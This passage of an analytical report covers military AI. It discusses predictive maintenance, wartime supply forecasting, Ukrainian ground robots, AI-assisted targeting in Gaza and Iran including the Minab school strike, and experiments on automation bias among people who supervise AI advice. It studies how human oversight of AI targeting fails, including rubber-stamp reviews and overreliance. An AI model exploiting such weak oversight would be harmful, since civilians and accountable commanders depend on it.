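Officials nevertheless reported large benefits. The Army credited predictive maintenance with avoiding four serious aircraft accidents. In another case, sensors on an Apache helicopter detected a fault in a gearbox that might have failed within hours, and a senior commander said the warning may have saved two lives. The Army also estimated that it had avoided $215 million in costs on Black Hawk helicopters over six years. The Marine Corps reported that after 18 months its amphibious assault vehicles had 32 percent less downtime and 6 percent higher availability. Industry sources made similar claims, including 20 percent fewer roadside breakdowns for trucks.

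GAO mentions no comparison group for any of these figures. Army officials told the auditors that they had neither a specific measure nor enough historical data to show cause and effect. The savings are estimates of what the services would otherwise have spent, and some are hard to reconcile with each other. For the Black Hawk, the Army reported 5,324 maintenance hours freed for other work along with the $215 million, or about $40,000 in savings per hour freed. For the Chinook, it reported $24 million and 6,237 hours, or less than $4,000 per hour. More expensive parts might explain the difference, but the published figures do not include a breakdown of the savings.

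The services also began with systems that were likely to do well. The Air Force chose the B-1 bomber and the KC-135 tanker partly because the people responsible for maintaining them had argued for the change. The Navy chose a class of destroyers with more reliable records than its other ships. These were sensible places to start, but an average unit should probably expect weaker results.

Lack of oxygen, pressure loss and similar problems affected pilots of the Navy's F/A-18s and related jets 13 times in fiscal year 2010 and 165 times in 2017. The Navy says that such episodes fell by about 80 percent after it introduced a predictive tool in 2019. The tool may not account for all of the drop, because unusually high numbers often fall without intervention and other safety measures may have contributed.

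A fair test would not be hard to arrange. The Army could fit the same sensors to the helicopters of ten battalions and choose five battalions at random to act on all the warnings. The other five would keep their usual maintenance schedule and receive only warnings of immediate danger. Analysts could then compare breakdowns, flying hours and spending.

In 2022 the Navy was tracking the share of its maintenance that was reactive, with a goal of 20 percent for the F/A-18. A squadron could move towards that goal by replacing sound parts, because each needless replacement adds to the planned work and so lowers the reactive share. The Navy has since adopted other measures, including maintenance hours per flight hour, which would rise with the extra work.

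In January 2026 GAO listed nine of its 16 recommendations as implemented and seven as open. All four services it examined now have an office responsible for predictive maintenance, but only the Navy has met the recommendations on measuring and monitoring results. The Navy has built a dashboard for its measures, but GAO does not report any results from it. The Army expects its first formally approved programmes in fiscal year 2027.

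### Forecasting fuel, ammunition and spare parts

A demand forecast combines many small estimates. For spare parts, planners multiply the expected flying hours by the failure rate. For fuel, they need the number of vehicles, the distance and the consumption on the expected terrain. Ammunition is harder to forecast because its use depends on what the enemy does and what the commander orders. Planners then add a reserve for bad months. Even for spare parts, the practice is fairly new. When GAO reviewed the services in 2022, they had only begun efforts to let units order parts before they need them.

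Forecasts based on peacetime records can fail in war even when the model is correct. Suppose a fleet flies 2,000 hours a month and one gearbox fails per 1,000 hours. The fleet needs two gearboxes in an average month, and if failures are independent, a stock of five is enough in 98 percent of months. In war the same fleet flies 8,000 hours a month and needs eight gearboxes on average, so five are enough in only 19 percent of months. Dust, battle damage and hurried repairs would probably raise the failure rate as well, which is a case of distribution shift. An offensive also raises demand in the same week for all the units that share a central reserve, whereas in peacetime their months of high demand come at different times.

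Wartime records can also mislead planners, because they show what units used, which may be less than they needed. Bidochko (2026) writes in *Drones, Robots and the New Cost of War* that small drones flown through a video link became ubiquitous in Ukraine in 2023, when artillery ammunition was scarce. A model trained on the number of shells fired that year would underestimate how many units needed. If the army then delivered shells according to the forecast, units could not fire more than the model predicted, and the new records would seem to confirm it. Planners can reduce this error by also recording the requests that depots could not fill.

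War also changes what an army needs. Ukraine made several thousand of these drones in 2022 and expects to make five million in 2026, an increase that no one could have predicted from pre-war records. Bidochko (2026), in *Ukraine’s Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival*, adds that drone attacks force units to scatter and fortify their positions. The units then need more batteries, electronic-warfare equipment and building materials, just as supplies become harder to deliver.

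### Ground robots at the Ukrainian front

The most dangerous part of a Ukrainian supply run is the last few kilometres, where drones can find and attack a pickup truck within minutes. Small wheeled or tracked ground robots now cross much of this zone in place of soldiers. They carry 200 to 300 kg, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Machines instead of people* (2026), and bring back the wounded and the dead. Heavy aerial drones deliver almost all the food, water and ammunition to some of the most forward positions.

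The number of missions has risen quickly. NDTV's *Ukraine's Ground Robots Carry Out 24,500 Missions This Year* (2026) gives 2,900 for November 2025. LB.ua's *Наземні роботи Сил оборони вперше виконали понад 30 тисяч місій за місяць* (2026) gives the ministry's monthly figures, which rise from 7,511 in January 2026 to 31,398 in October and total about 171,000 supply and evacuation missions. At least until May, the growth came from more units using robots. Bidochko reports that the number of units with robots rose from 117 in January to 230 in May, which works out to an average of 64 missions per unit in January and 61 in May.

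Units log these missions themselves in Delta, the Ukrainian military's battlefield-management software. Specialists from Brave1, the government's defence-technology platform, then verify them, according to UA.News' *For the first time, the Defense Forces' ground units carried out more*. Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026) reports that each successful mission earns the unit points, which it can spend on equipment. Verification makes invented missions less likely, but the points give units a reason to log successes they might once have left unrecorded and no reason to log failures. Outsiders cannot calculate a success rate from the ministry's figures for the first half of the year, which, according to OKDiario's *Tras el récord de 17.000 misiones completadas en junio* (2026), omitted robots lost, missions failed and distances covered.

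The evidence on losses is mostly anecdotal. In late 2025 Maksym Vasylchenko, head of the robot maker Tencore, said one brigade had reported losing two to five robots a day, or 60 to 150 a month. By NDTV's figures, the average unit completed 43 missions in November 2025, so the brigade must have been an unusually heavy user or lost many robots before they completed a mission. By contrast, the Lowy Institute's *Ukraine ground robots are increasingly going offensive* cites a soldier whose unit used one robot for 18 trips in a month.

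*Ground robots*, a personal web page, gives an unverified average life of seven to eight missions for a supply robot. At that rate, 171,000 missions would have used up about 23,000 robots. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine states in *UGVs have performed over 100,000 frontline missions* (2026) that it had contracted for more than 22,000 by August. The two numbers are close, but this only weakly supports the web page's figure, because the contracted robots may not all have been delivered and the mission count excludes failures.

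Ukraine's counts of Russian losses are also inconsistent. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, points out that as of 23 November, the General Staff's tally since 2022 was only 3,213. The larger count may include every hit and the smaller only confirmed losses.

Claims about the share of supplies that robots carry tend to come from units that use them heavily. The 21st Unmanned Systems Regiment reports that robots make up to 90 percent of its deliveries. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s war logistics go robotic in battle zones* gives 50 to 80 percent for several brigades, but that figure includes aerial drones. The 3rd Assault Brigade says its robots moved 30 tons in January 2025 and 300 tons a month a year later. At 250 kg per trip, 300 tons would take about 1,200 trips, roughly one in six of all the missions recorded in January 2026, so most units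 evidently moved far less.

People drive nearly all of these vehicles by remote control. Bidochko finds that most systems described as autonomous follow a set path or avoid simple obstacles, while an operator makes the important decisions. The chief executive of Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1 percent of the systems used in combat are truly autonomous, though his estimate covers more than ground robots. The missions are therefore good evidence that remote control can work on a large scale, but they show little about autonomous navigation.

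Operators could control many early robots from only two to five kilometres away, but supply routes now run for 15 to 20 kilometres. A broken video link can also leave a vehicle stranded in a crater. During the rescue of a wounded soldier near Pokrovsk in March 2026, a robot took 12 hours to travel about 12 kilometres each way. A drone hit the robot and it briefly lost contact, but the soldier survived.

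Operators' habits can add to the losses. Euromaidan Press' *As UGV adoption soars, Ukraine must write the playbook* describes operators who used the same supply route for half a year, long enough for Russian drone pilots to learn it. Route-planning software that favoured routes that had worked before could easily repeat this mistake.

The ministry describes each mission as lives potentially saved, which is plausible in some cases. Six robots were lost trying to reach a soldier who had been trapped for 33 days, and a seventh brought him back alive. But commanders might never have sent people on many of the other trips. A 2024 forecast from a Ukrainian General Staff model, made before robots were common, estimated that using them systematically could reduce personnel losses in the units they support by up to 30 percent. The ministry could now check this estimate by comparing casualties per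 ton delivered in brigades that face similar conditions but use robots to different degrees.

### Oversight and the decision to fight

People can correct many mistakes in supply and maintenance. A depot can take back a surplus gearbox, and a unit that receives too few batteries can ask for more. The effects of a mistake usually appear within weeks or months and leave something to inspect. An army can therefore reasonably let software reorder routine parts by itself while a person checks a sample of the orders and the totals.

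Some errors are irreversible, such as a gearbox failure in flight or a lost link that strands a robot with a wounded soldier on board. When mechanics replace a gearbox early, nobody can be certain that it would have failed that month, although cracks are strong evidence. Supervisors need records of failures as well as successes, which Ukraine's public mission counts do not provide.

A supply forecast has far more serious consequences when a commander uses it to decide whether to attack. Suppose a brigade has 6,000 shells and the software, using records from a quiet month, predicts that it will fire 400 a day. The shells should last 15 days, so the commander approves a ten-day attack. If the brigade fires 1,000 a day instead, it runs out after six days with its troops in the open. If the forecast is too high, a commander may abandon a position that the brigade could have held.

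The software in this example does not select targets, so rules that cover only targeting would not apply to it. The commander would be better informed if the forecast stated the assumed rate of fire and gave a range, such as 6 to 15 days. Staff could then ask whether the planned attack was likely to resemble the quiet month.

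## What reporting on Gaza and Iran shows about AI-assisted targeting

Israel used targeting software in Gaza and the United States used it in Iran, but outsiders have no logs of what the software proposed, what reviewers saw or how long they looked. The public evidence consists of leaks, interviews with mostly anonymous officers, satellite images, photographs of missile fragments and official denials.

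Investigators can use satellite images to work out when a wall was built and fragments to identify a missile, but this evidence cannot show why someone chose a target. Officers can explain the choice, though each knows only part of the process and some have reason to blame the software, the budget or another office.

Many articles also repeat a single investigation, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Bloomberg interviewed more than two dozen current and former US officials about the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, and outlets from India to Bulgaria summarised its findings in September 2026. Outlook India credits much the same findings to the Washington Post. The Los Angeles Times' earlier *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026) probably comes from Bloomberg too, because the summary in The Decoder's *The US military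 used AI to pick thousands of targets* mentions an agency's reply to Bloomberg.

### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

Yuval Abraham gave the fullest public account of Lavender, Israel's system for scoring people, in an April 2024 investigation for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call. Six Israeli intelligence officers told him how it worked. Developers gave the system data on people the army already considered members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It learned which features these people shared, such as belonging to a messaging group with a known militant or changing phones often. It then scored almost every resident of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. Anyone who scored above a threshold became a possible target, and early in the war as many as 37,000 people did.

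Innocent people can share the same features. The officers said that the system sometimes flagged police and civil-defence workers, relatives of militants, and people who shared a militant's name or had been given his old phone. One source added that the training data used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included some civil-defence workers, which, if true, may explain why the system flagged such workers.

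The claimed accuracy of 90 percent comes from a check about two weeks into the war. According to the officers, staff manually examined several hundred people whom Lavender had flagged and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the lists. Because the sample contained only flagged people, the figure measures precision and does not indicate how many militants the system missed.

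At that precision, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have had no such affiliation. If the sample had 300 people, the margin of error would be about 3.4 percentage points, so the number wrongly flagged could be from about 2,400 to 5,000. The estimate also depends on the threshold in use when the sample was checked. One officer said the number of targets kept changing with the definition of a Hamas operative. If commanders later lowered the threshold to get more targets, precision probably fell.

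Human review could have removed some of the errors, but one officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that it was a man. At that pace, one person could approve all 37,000 targets in about 206 hours. The check would catch a woman flagged by mistake, but not a man using a militant's old phone.

A correct identification could still lead to many civilian deaths. A program called Where's Daddy? alerted officers when a target entered his family home, where the air force often bombed him. The officers said that commanders had accepted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for one junior militant.

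The Israeli military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Analysts in some units could have spent only 20 seconds per target despite such a directive. The military's denial that it uses AI for prediction is harder to reconcile with a talk that the Guardian reported on days after the investigation appeared. In the 2023 talk, a data-science chief in Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, described using machine learning during the fighting of 2021 to find unknown militants who resembled known ones. The talk supports the officers' account of the technique but does not confirm their account of how the army used Lavender after October 2023.

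Israel has been more open about Gospel, which proposes buildings and other structures as targets. In November 2023 the military wrote that the goal is for Gospel's recommendation to match an analyst's own identification completely. Frequent matches would be good evidence of accuracy if analysts made their identifications before seeing the recommendations, but otherwise they might have just accepted what Gospel recommended. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, said that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza and that the software produced 100 a day, but he did not say how many were correct.

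Later reporting has confirmed parts of Abraham's account. In December 2024 the New York Times described an order of 7 October 2023 that let officers risk the lives of up to 20 civilians in a strike. The military acknowledged changing its rules but said it had complied with the law. In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead in May, when the Gaza health ministry's death toll was about 53,000. The gap between these numbers includes bystanders, unidentified fighters and people killed in attacks unrelated to Lavender, so it doesn't measure Lavender's errors. To measure those, a researcher would need the original sample, the later thresholds and a record of who was attacked because of a score.

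### The pace of strikes in Iran

The American campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026 and hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible before the Maven Smart System. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) puts the total after one month at 13,000, an average of about 430 a day. Israel reported striking about 15,000 targets in its first 35 days in Gaza, a similar daily average.

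Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who studies war, told Fortune (2026) that it would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" to carry out the attack in this way without AI. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said Maven identified top-priority targets and helped choose weapons to use against them.

However, some of the preparation was much older than the software. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that US Central Command (Centcom) keeps a list of fixed targets that the United States has built up over decades. Albergotti's sources say the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. CSIS does not explain its baseline for the tenfold increase, so readers cannot tell how much of the speed came from AI and how much from the existing list.

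Accounts also differ on the role of Claude, Maven's language model. The Decoder writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Military Times reports that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers but does not directly create targets. A point of interest can become a target after a few more steps, so the reports may differ partly in wording. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, has said that people make the final decisions about what to attack and when.

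### How the Minab school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a military force separate from Iran's regular army. The building had once been inside the base. Amnesty International concluded from satellite images that the wall separating the school from the base was built between 2013 and 2016, according to Military Times. Bloomberg found that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. An image from 2018 showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared in Iranian business listings.

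An American intelligence analyst recorded the changes in 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times. But the analyst used a digital tool that was not linked to the official database the military uses to develop targets, and commanders never received the information. Other staff reviewed the building several more times in the following years, and none updated the official entry.

According to The Decoder, that database, known as MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, and GAO pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. At least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. During the war in Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were already 10 or 20 years old.

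Targeting staff could still have discovered the school by looking at a recent picture. The New York Times reported in June that they had used seven-year-old images that did not show it, according to NDTV. Images that old would date from about 2019, yet the commercial image from 2018 already showed a playground. The military's images may have been less clear, or a little older than reported, or they may have shown the building but nobody recognised it as a school. The unreleased Pentagon inquiry should be able to settle this.

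In the last days of February, the White House ordered a large opening attack. The New Indian Express, citing Bloomberg, reports that the collapse of negotiations left staff only days to assess and approve more than 1,000 targets. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*, citing the Washington Post, reports that some of the intelligence was several years old and that staff had added hundreds of locations to lists of potential targets in the preceding weeks. The number of reviewers is not public, but if ten had each worked 12 hours a day for three days, they would have had about 22 minutes per target.

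The urgency was partly a choice. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel at the Pentagon, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from reacting to an attack. A school next to a naval base is a fixed site, so someone could have checked it weeks or years earlier.

The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites three sources who told CNN that officials, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify outdated intelligence. The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's platform for developing targets, which the article does not identify as Maven. Their usefulness also depends on how many targets carried them. In a database full of old entries, an alert based only on age would appear so often that it would hardly help staff find the school.

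American procedure also offered target vetting, an optional step in which staff check the accuracy of the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone started it in this case. Albergotti's sources describe another review in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Reviewers who notice something odd can ask for computer vision to compare old and new images, though a reviewer who sees only the old image has little reason to ask. It is also unclear whether anyone asked for this comparison at Minab.

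No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the target, though one might have questioned it. According to the officials who spoke to Bloomberg, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut such staff across the Pentagon by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20, and Centcom's team had shrunk from ten people to one. Review by these specialists was not mandatory, so even a full team might not have examined this site, but ten people could at least have checked a sample of the most doubtful targets.

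Bloomberg's sources also said that some Centcom staff trusted Maven too much, expecting it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. This may be a case of automation bias, but it is also a misunderstanding of what the product did. Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in the intelligence, and that nothing pointed to a failure of its software. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the data, but said that users often form their own ideas of what such tools do. The data may have gone unchecked because staff expected Maven to check it and Palantir expected the staff to do so.

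The details in NDTV's article support a weaker conclusion than its headline, which blames an AI "kill chain". The school's old classification was entered into Maven with the other potential targets, and the site was among those recommended for the first day. Intelligence staff, lawyers and commanders then reviewed the proposed targets. No public evidence shows that software alone chose the school or ordered the strike. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* adds that there is no evidence of a malfunction. Retired General David Petraeus said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), but this was not a finding of the inquiry.

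### The evidence of American responsibility and the unreleased inquiry

Physical evidence supports the conclusion that American missiles hit the school. Just Security reports that the research group Bellingcat identified the location of a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile striking the neighbouring base on the same day. Experts matched photographed fragments to Tomahawk parts, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use the missile. According to a New York Times analysis cited by Polskie Radio, American missiles hit at least six other buildings on the base, two of them in the middle of the roof. This precision makes a stray missile less likely and suggests that someone had listed the school as one of the base's buildings. Israel denied any role, and two Israeli officials told The Washington Post (2026) that the Americans had not discussed this target with the Israeli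 military.

President Trump at first blamed Iran. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found that American forces were likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). Cooper ordered a fuller investigation and chose an Air Force general from outside his command to lead it. The Los Angeles Times reports that the general submitted the results in April, but Centcom was still reviewing them in June. In July, Democratic senators asked for the results to be released within a week. The next day, Trump said he doubted that anyone would ever be able to say what had happened.

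In October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to withhold the inquiry's report until after the midterm elections on 3 November. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) carried the same claim. On 22 November 72news.ru's *Хуситы атаковали нефтеперерабатывающий завод в Саудовской Аравии* (2026), a Russian article that draws on The Atlantic, still listed the causes of the strike among the matters the Pentagon had not explained. No official release was known by early December, so the most detailed account of the inquiry still comes from people who spoke to Bloomberg anonymously.

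A United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of attacking a civilian object. According to NDTV, the mission wrote that the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". "Reasonable grounds" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal conviction requires. The mission did not have the Pentagon's logs, so its finding concerns the duty to check the target and does not establish what part Maven played. Human Rights Watch had argued in *Iran* (2026) that the use of outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

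### How many people died

Reported death tolls from the Minab school strike range from 157 to nearly 200. AFP's *What we know about alleged strike on Iran school* (2026) cites one reason, which is that the agency could not reach the site to verify the toll and foreign media need explicit approval from the Iranian authorities to report there. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, used dozens of sources to identify victims by name and piece together their family ties. Its count covers both the school and a pharmacy next door. Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gives an early figure, and Fakti.bg's *US used AI in Minab school strike that killed 175* attributes its figure to the Iranian authorities.

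| Who gives the count | Killed | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| UN fact-finding mission, cited by EconoTimes | 157 | 123 |
| Airwars, updated October 2026 | at least 157 | the vast majority |
| Michigan Public, March 2026 | at least 165 | many |
| UN and Iranian officials, cited by Military Times | at least 168 | more than 100 under 12 |
| Iranian authorities, cited by Fakti.bg | 175 | 168 schoolgirls |
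| Los Angeles Times, June 2026 | nearly 200 | an estimated 120 |

One report gives 168 as the total and another gives it as the number of schoolgirls, so one of them may have confused the two. The best-supported total is 157, because Airwars built its count from individual names and the UN mission reached the same number, though they may have used some of the same lists. The UN mission counted two missiles, while Military Times describes one.

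### Whether automation spread the error or could have caught it

People made the original mistake before the war, when they classified the site, failed to update its entry and kept the 2019 note in a separate system. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places the strike in a series of American errors, including a 2015 attack on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. An even closer precedent is the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999. CIA director George Tenet told Congress at the time that the databases used to check targets did not contain the embassy's correct location and that no later review had caught the mistake. The embassy bombing happened without modern AI, so the Minab error could have happened without it too.

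Automation can still make such errors more frequent by increasing the number of targets. Suppose that 1 percent of the buildings in a target database have since become civilian. At that error rate, a force that attacks 100 targets in a day would hit one such building on average, and a force that attacks 1,000 would hit ten. If the larger number also leaves less time for each check, the error rate rises too. A smaller first wave might also have left out the school, a minor building at the edge of a naval base, although nobody outside the military knows how high it ranked as a target.

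Maven may also have made the old classification look more reliable simply by displaying it in a clear, current-looking list alongside targets that staff had verified recently. The New Indian Express reports that confidence in the site's military status stayed high through every stage of review. If each reviewer relied on the same database entry, five approvals gave little more assurance than one.

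Albergotti, by contrast, thinks AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake. A program can compare thousands of old and new images, search the web for a school at each set of coordinates and look through notes in several databases. The claim is technically plausible because the necessary information was public or already in an American system. Some targeting experts quoted by the Los Angeles Times similarly propose automatically checking targets against services such as Google Maps and sending anomalies to a person.

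But the evidence for this view is hypothetical. Maven was in use and did not catch the error. Some of Albergotti's sources are former military officials, who may have an interest in defending the technology. His article dates from March, six months before Bloomberg described overreliance at Centcom. The officials who told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause also spoke before Bloomberg's report. Their statements remain credible on the origin of the error but do not address whether people checked less because they trusted the software. Jack Shanahan, the first head of Project Maven, blames the institution as well. He told the Los Angeles Times that there is no excuse for a command that fails to verify its intelligence, and that even in 2017 he could hardly find people for targeting jobs.

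An automatic check would also need people to act on its alerts. Suppose that ten of 1,000 targets have become civilian sites, and that the check flags nine of them but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the other 990. Staff would have 108 alerts to examine, which would take 54 hours at half an hour each. A team of ten could finish in a day, while one person working 12 hours a day would need more than four days. Cutting Centcom's civilian-harm team to one person would therefore have made even a good automatic check much less useful in the days before the attack. According to CNN's sources, officials had at least some warnings and chose not to spend time on them, which suggests the same problem.

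The available reporting therefore supports parts of both readings. An old human error came first, and the speed and size of the operation made it harder to correct. Connected software could probably have found the contradiction between the 2019 note and the official entry, but someone would still have needed time to read the alert and authority to remove the target. Judging whether Maven itself made the strike more likely would require facts available only from the logs, such as how it ranked the school, what date it displayed for the intelligence and how long each reviewer had the file open.

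Individual cases also can't show whether such software raises or lowers civilian deaths overall. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early American use of Maven in Somalia had reduced harm. Civilian harm increased when the technology was introduced, but the technology may not have been the cause. The Trump administration also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, and troops there soon stopped using Maven's first models. A better comparison would match strikes with and without the software by type of target, location and rules of engagement.

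Since Minab, the military and its supplier have turned to more automation. Palantir has added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it, according to NDTV. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Centcom has tightened its procedures and uses AI more widely to verify intelligence. Neither Palantir nor Centcom has published a test of these checks. Testers could mix old database entries for sites now known to be schools or clinics with current military sites, then count how many the software flags and how many of those a reviewer removes in the time available before a real attack.

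## Experiments on people who supervise machines

An analyst, lawyer or commander who reviews a proposed target can usually reject it. That gives them control over the outcome only if they notice the software's errors in time to stop the strike. Richard and colleagues warn that human oversight "cannot be assumed from the mere presence of an operator".

The share of targets that a reviewer approves is a poor measure of control. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, ten of them wrong, and two officers approve 95 each. One officer rejects five of the wrong targets, while the other rejects five correct ones and approves all ten wrong ones. Anyone who doesn't know which targets are wrong can't tell the two records apart. Experimenters do know, because they invent the cases or use well-documented events.

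### Errors of acceptance and omission

Automation bias can lead a person to act on wrong advice, for example by approving a strike on a bus that the software has labelled a missile launcher. Psychologists call this an error of commission. The bias can also lead to an error of omission, in which a person fails to act on something the software has not flagged, such as a launcher it missed. The opposite tendency is algorithm aversion, the rejection of a machine's advice despite evidence that it is more reliable than one's own judgement.

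More accurate software can make people less careful. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review which found that people made more automation-bias errors when software was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

In a hypothetical example, a military unit's software makes 1,000 recommendations, of which 100 are wrong, and an alert reviewer catches 80 of the errors, leaving 20. A better version makes only ten errors, but the reviewer has come to trust it and catches three, leaving seven. Fewer errors get through, although the reviewer now contributes little. If the unit then moves to unfamiliar terrain and the software again makes 100 errors, a reviewer who still catches only 30 percent will let 70 through.

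### Nine thousand people identifying aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) ran the largest experiment on automation bias in a military task, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They recruited about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the shape of the wings and tail, and practised on five pictures with feedback. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten aircraft with partly or fully hidden features.

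After most answers, participants saw a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The experimenters chose at random whether the recommendation was right. They also told some participants that the adviser had undergone "extensive testing and training" and others that testing was still going on.

People changed their answers in 23 percent of the rounds with a recommendation. How often they did so after AI advice depended on their background in AI, a combined measure of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated chance of a change was 20 percent for people with the least background, 25 percent for those with a moderate amount, and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. Describing the AI as extensively tested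 mattered less, raising the rate of changes by about 1.7 percentage points.

These figures measure reliance on advice, which is not always a mistake. Participants correctly identified 53 percent of the practice aircraft on average, while guessing would have given 50 percent, and someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own answer to a recommendation. The high end of the curve is also based on few people, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both questions about AI correctly. The experiment is therefore better evidence about who relies on advice than about how often a trained operator would accept wrong advice.

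### Cadets at West Point

Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were no older than 25. They looked for automation bias only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice using the visible features alone.

The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, and the public did so in 9.0 percent. Both figures appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right. In the rounds where the AI was wrong, cadets adopted the error an estimated 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent. These estimates come from the researchers' statistical model, which adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI.

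Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that aversion was more common than automation bias. The 45 percent is probably inflated. The AI was right in only about half of the rounds, so people would have had to reject nine out of ten correct recommendations. But the cadets had identified 77 percent of the practice aircraft correctly, so correct advice should usually have matched their first answer. The count seems to include many people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with them.

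The cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's description. They changed their answers in 8.5 percent of rounds when they believed the adviser had been tested extensively and in 4.6 percent when they believed testing was unfinished, while the public reacted almost equally to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues interpret this as well-calibrated trust. The cadets responded sensibly to what they had been told, but the "tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. A supplier's false assurance might therefore mislead cadets more than other people their age.

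Military training may explain why the cadets accepted fewer errors, though Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove this. The cadets had also chosen a military career and passed a selective admissions process. They all attended an American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries and had answered three years earlier, before most people had used a chatbot. Cadets are also not yet serving officers, and the experiment could not measure errors of omission.

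### Drone operators with seconds to decide

Experiments in which soldiers decide whether to attack come closer to the work of a targeting cell. In *Split-Second Decisions*, cadets and officers played drone operators and chose whether to bomb a position, with or without AI advice, some of which was obviously wrong. Before the experiment, five expert officers rated 128 invented situations that differed in the importance of the target and the risks to civilians, buildings and allied troops, and the researchers used these ratings to identify the morally difficult cases.

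AI assistance made participants more likely to follow wrong and morally questionable recommendations. Time pressure did not strengthen this effect, contrary to the researchers' expectations. *The impact of time constraints on moral decision making*, which appears to describe the same experiment, gives the time limits as 15 seconds and 4 seconds. Neither limit is long enough to open a second intelligence source, so the result does not rule out that an officer with ten minutes would do better.

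However, Borghoff and colleagues cite a study by Hermanns and Teubner in which time pressure made people worse at telling correct AI answers from faulty ones, particularly when the task was complex or the AI unreliable. The two results may be compatible. People can recognise an obviously bad suggestion in four seconds if they are willing to reject it, but they need longer to find a subtle error in a plausible one.

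The kind of advice an AI gives also affects decisions. *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions* (2025) compared an aggressive AI with a conservative one and found that both influenced participants' decisions in morally difficult situations. Participants also reported feeling less responsible when they worked with either AI. Participants in *Split-Second Decisions* also felt less responsible, especially under high time pressure, but they seemed to readjust their sense of responsibility when the AI made mistakes.

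Whoever sets the software's aggressiveness therefore has some control over decisions that other people formally make. Kahn and colleagues take a similar view of Lavender. They think the early reports that Israeli reviewers had only seconds per target were probably wrong, and that the system's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had agreed to accept.

### Soldiers who investigated a gas attack

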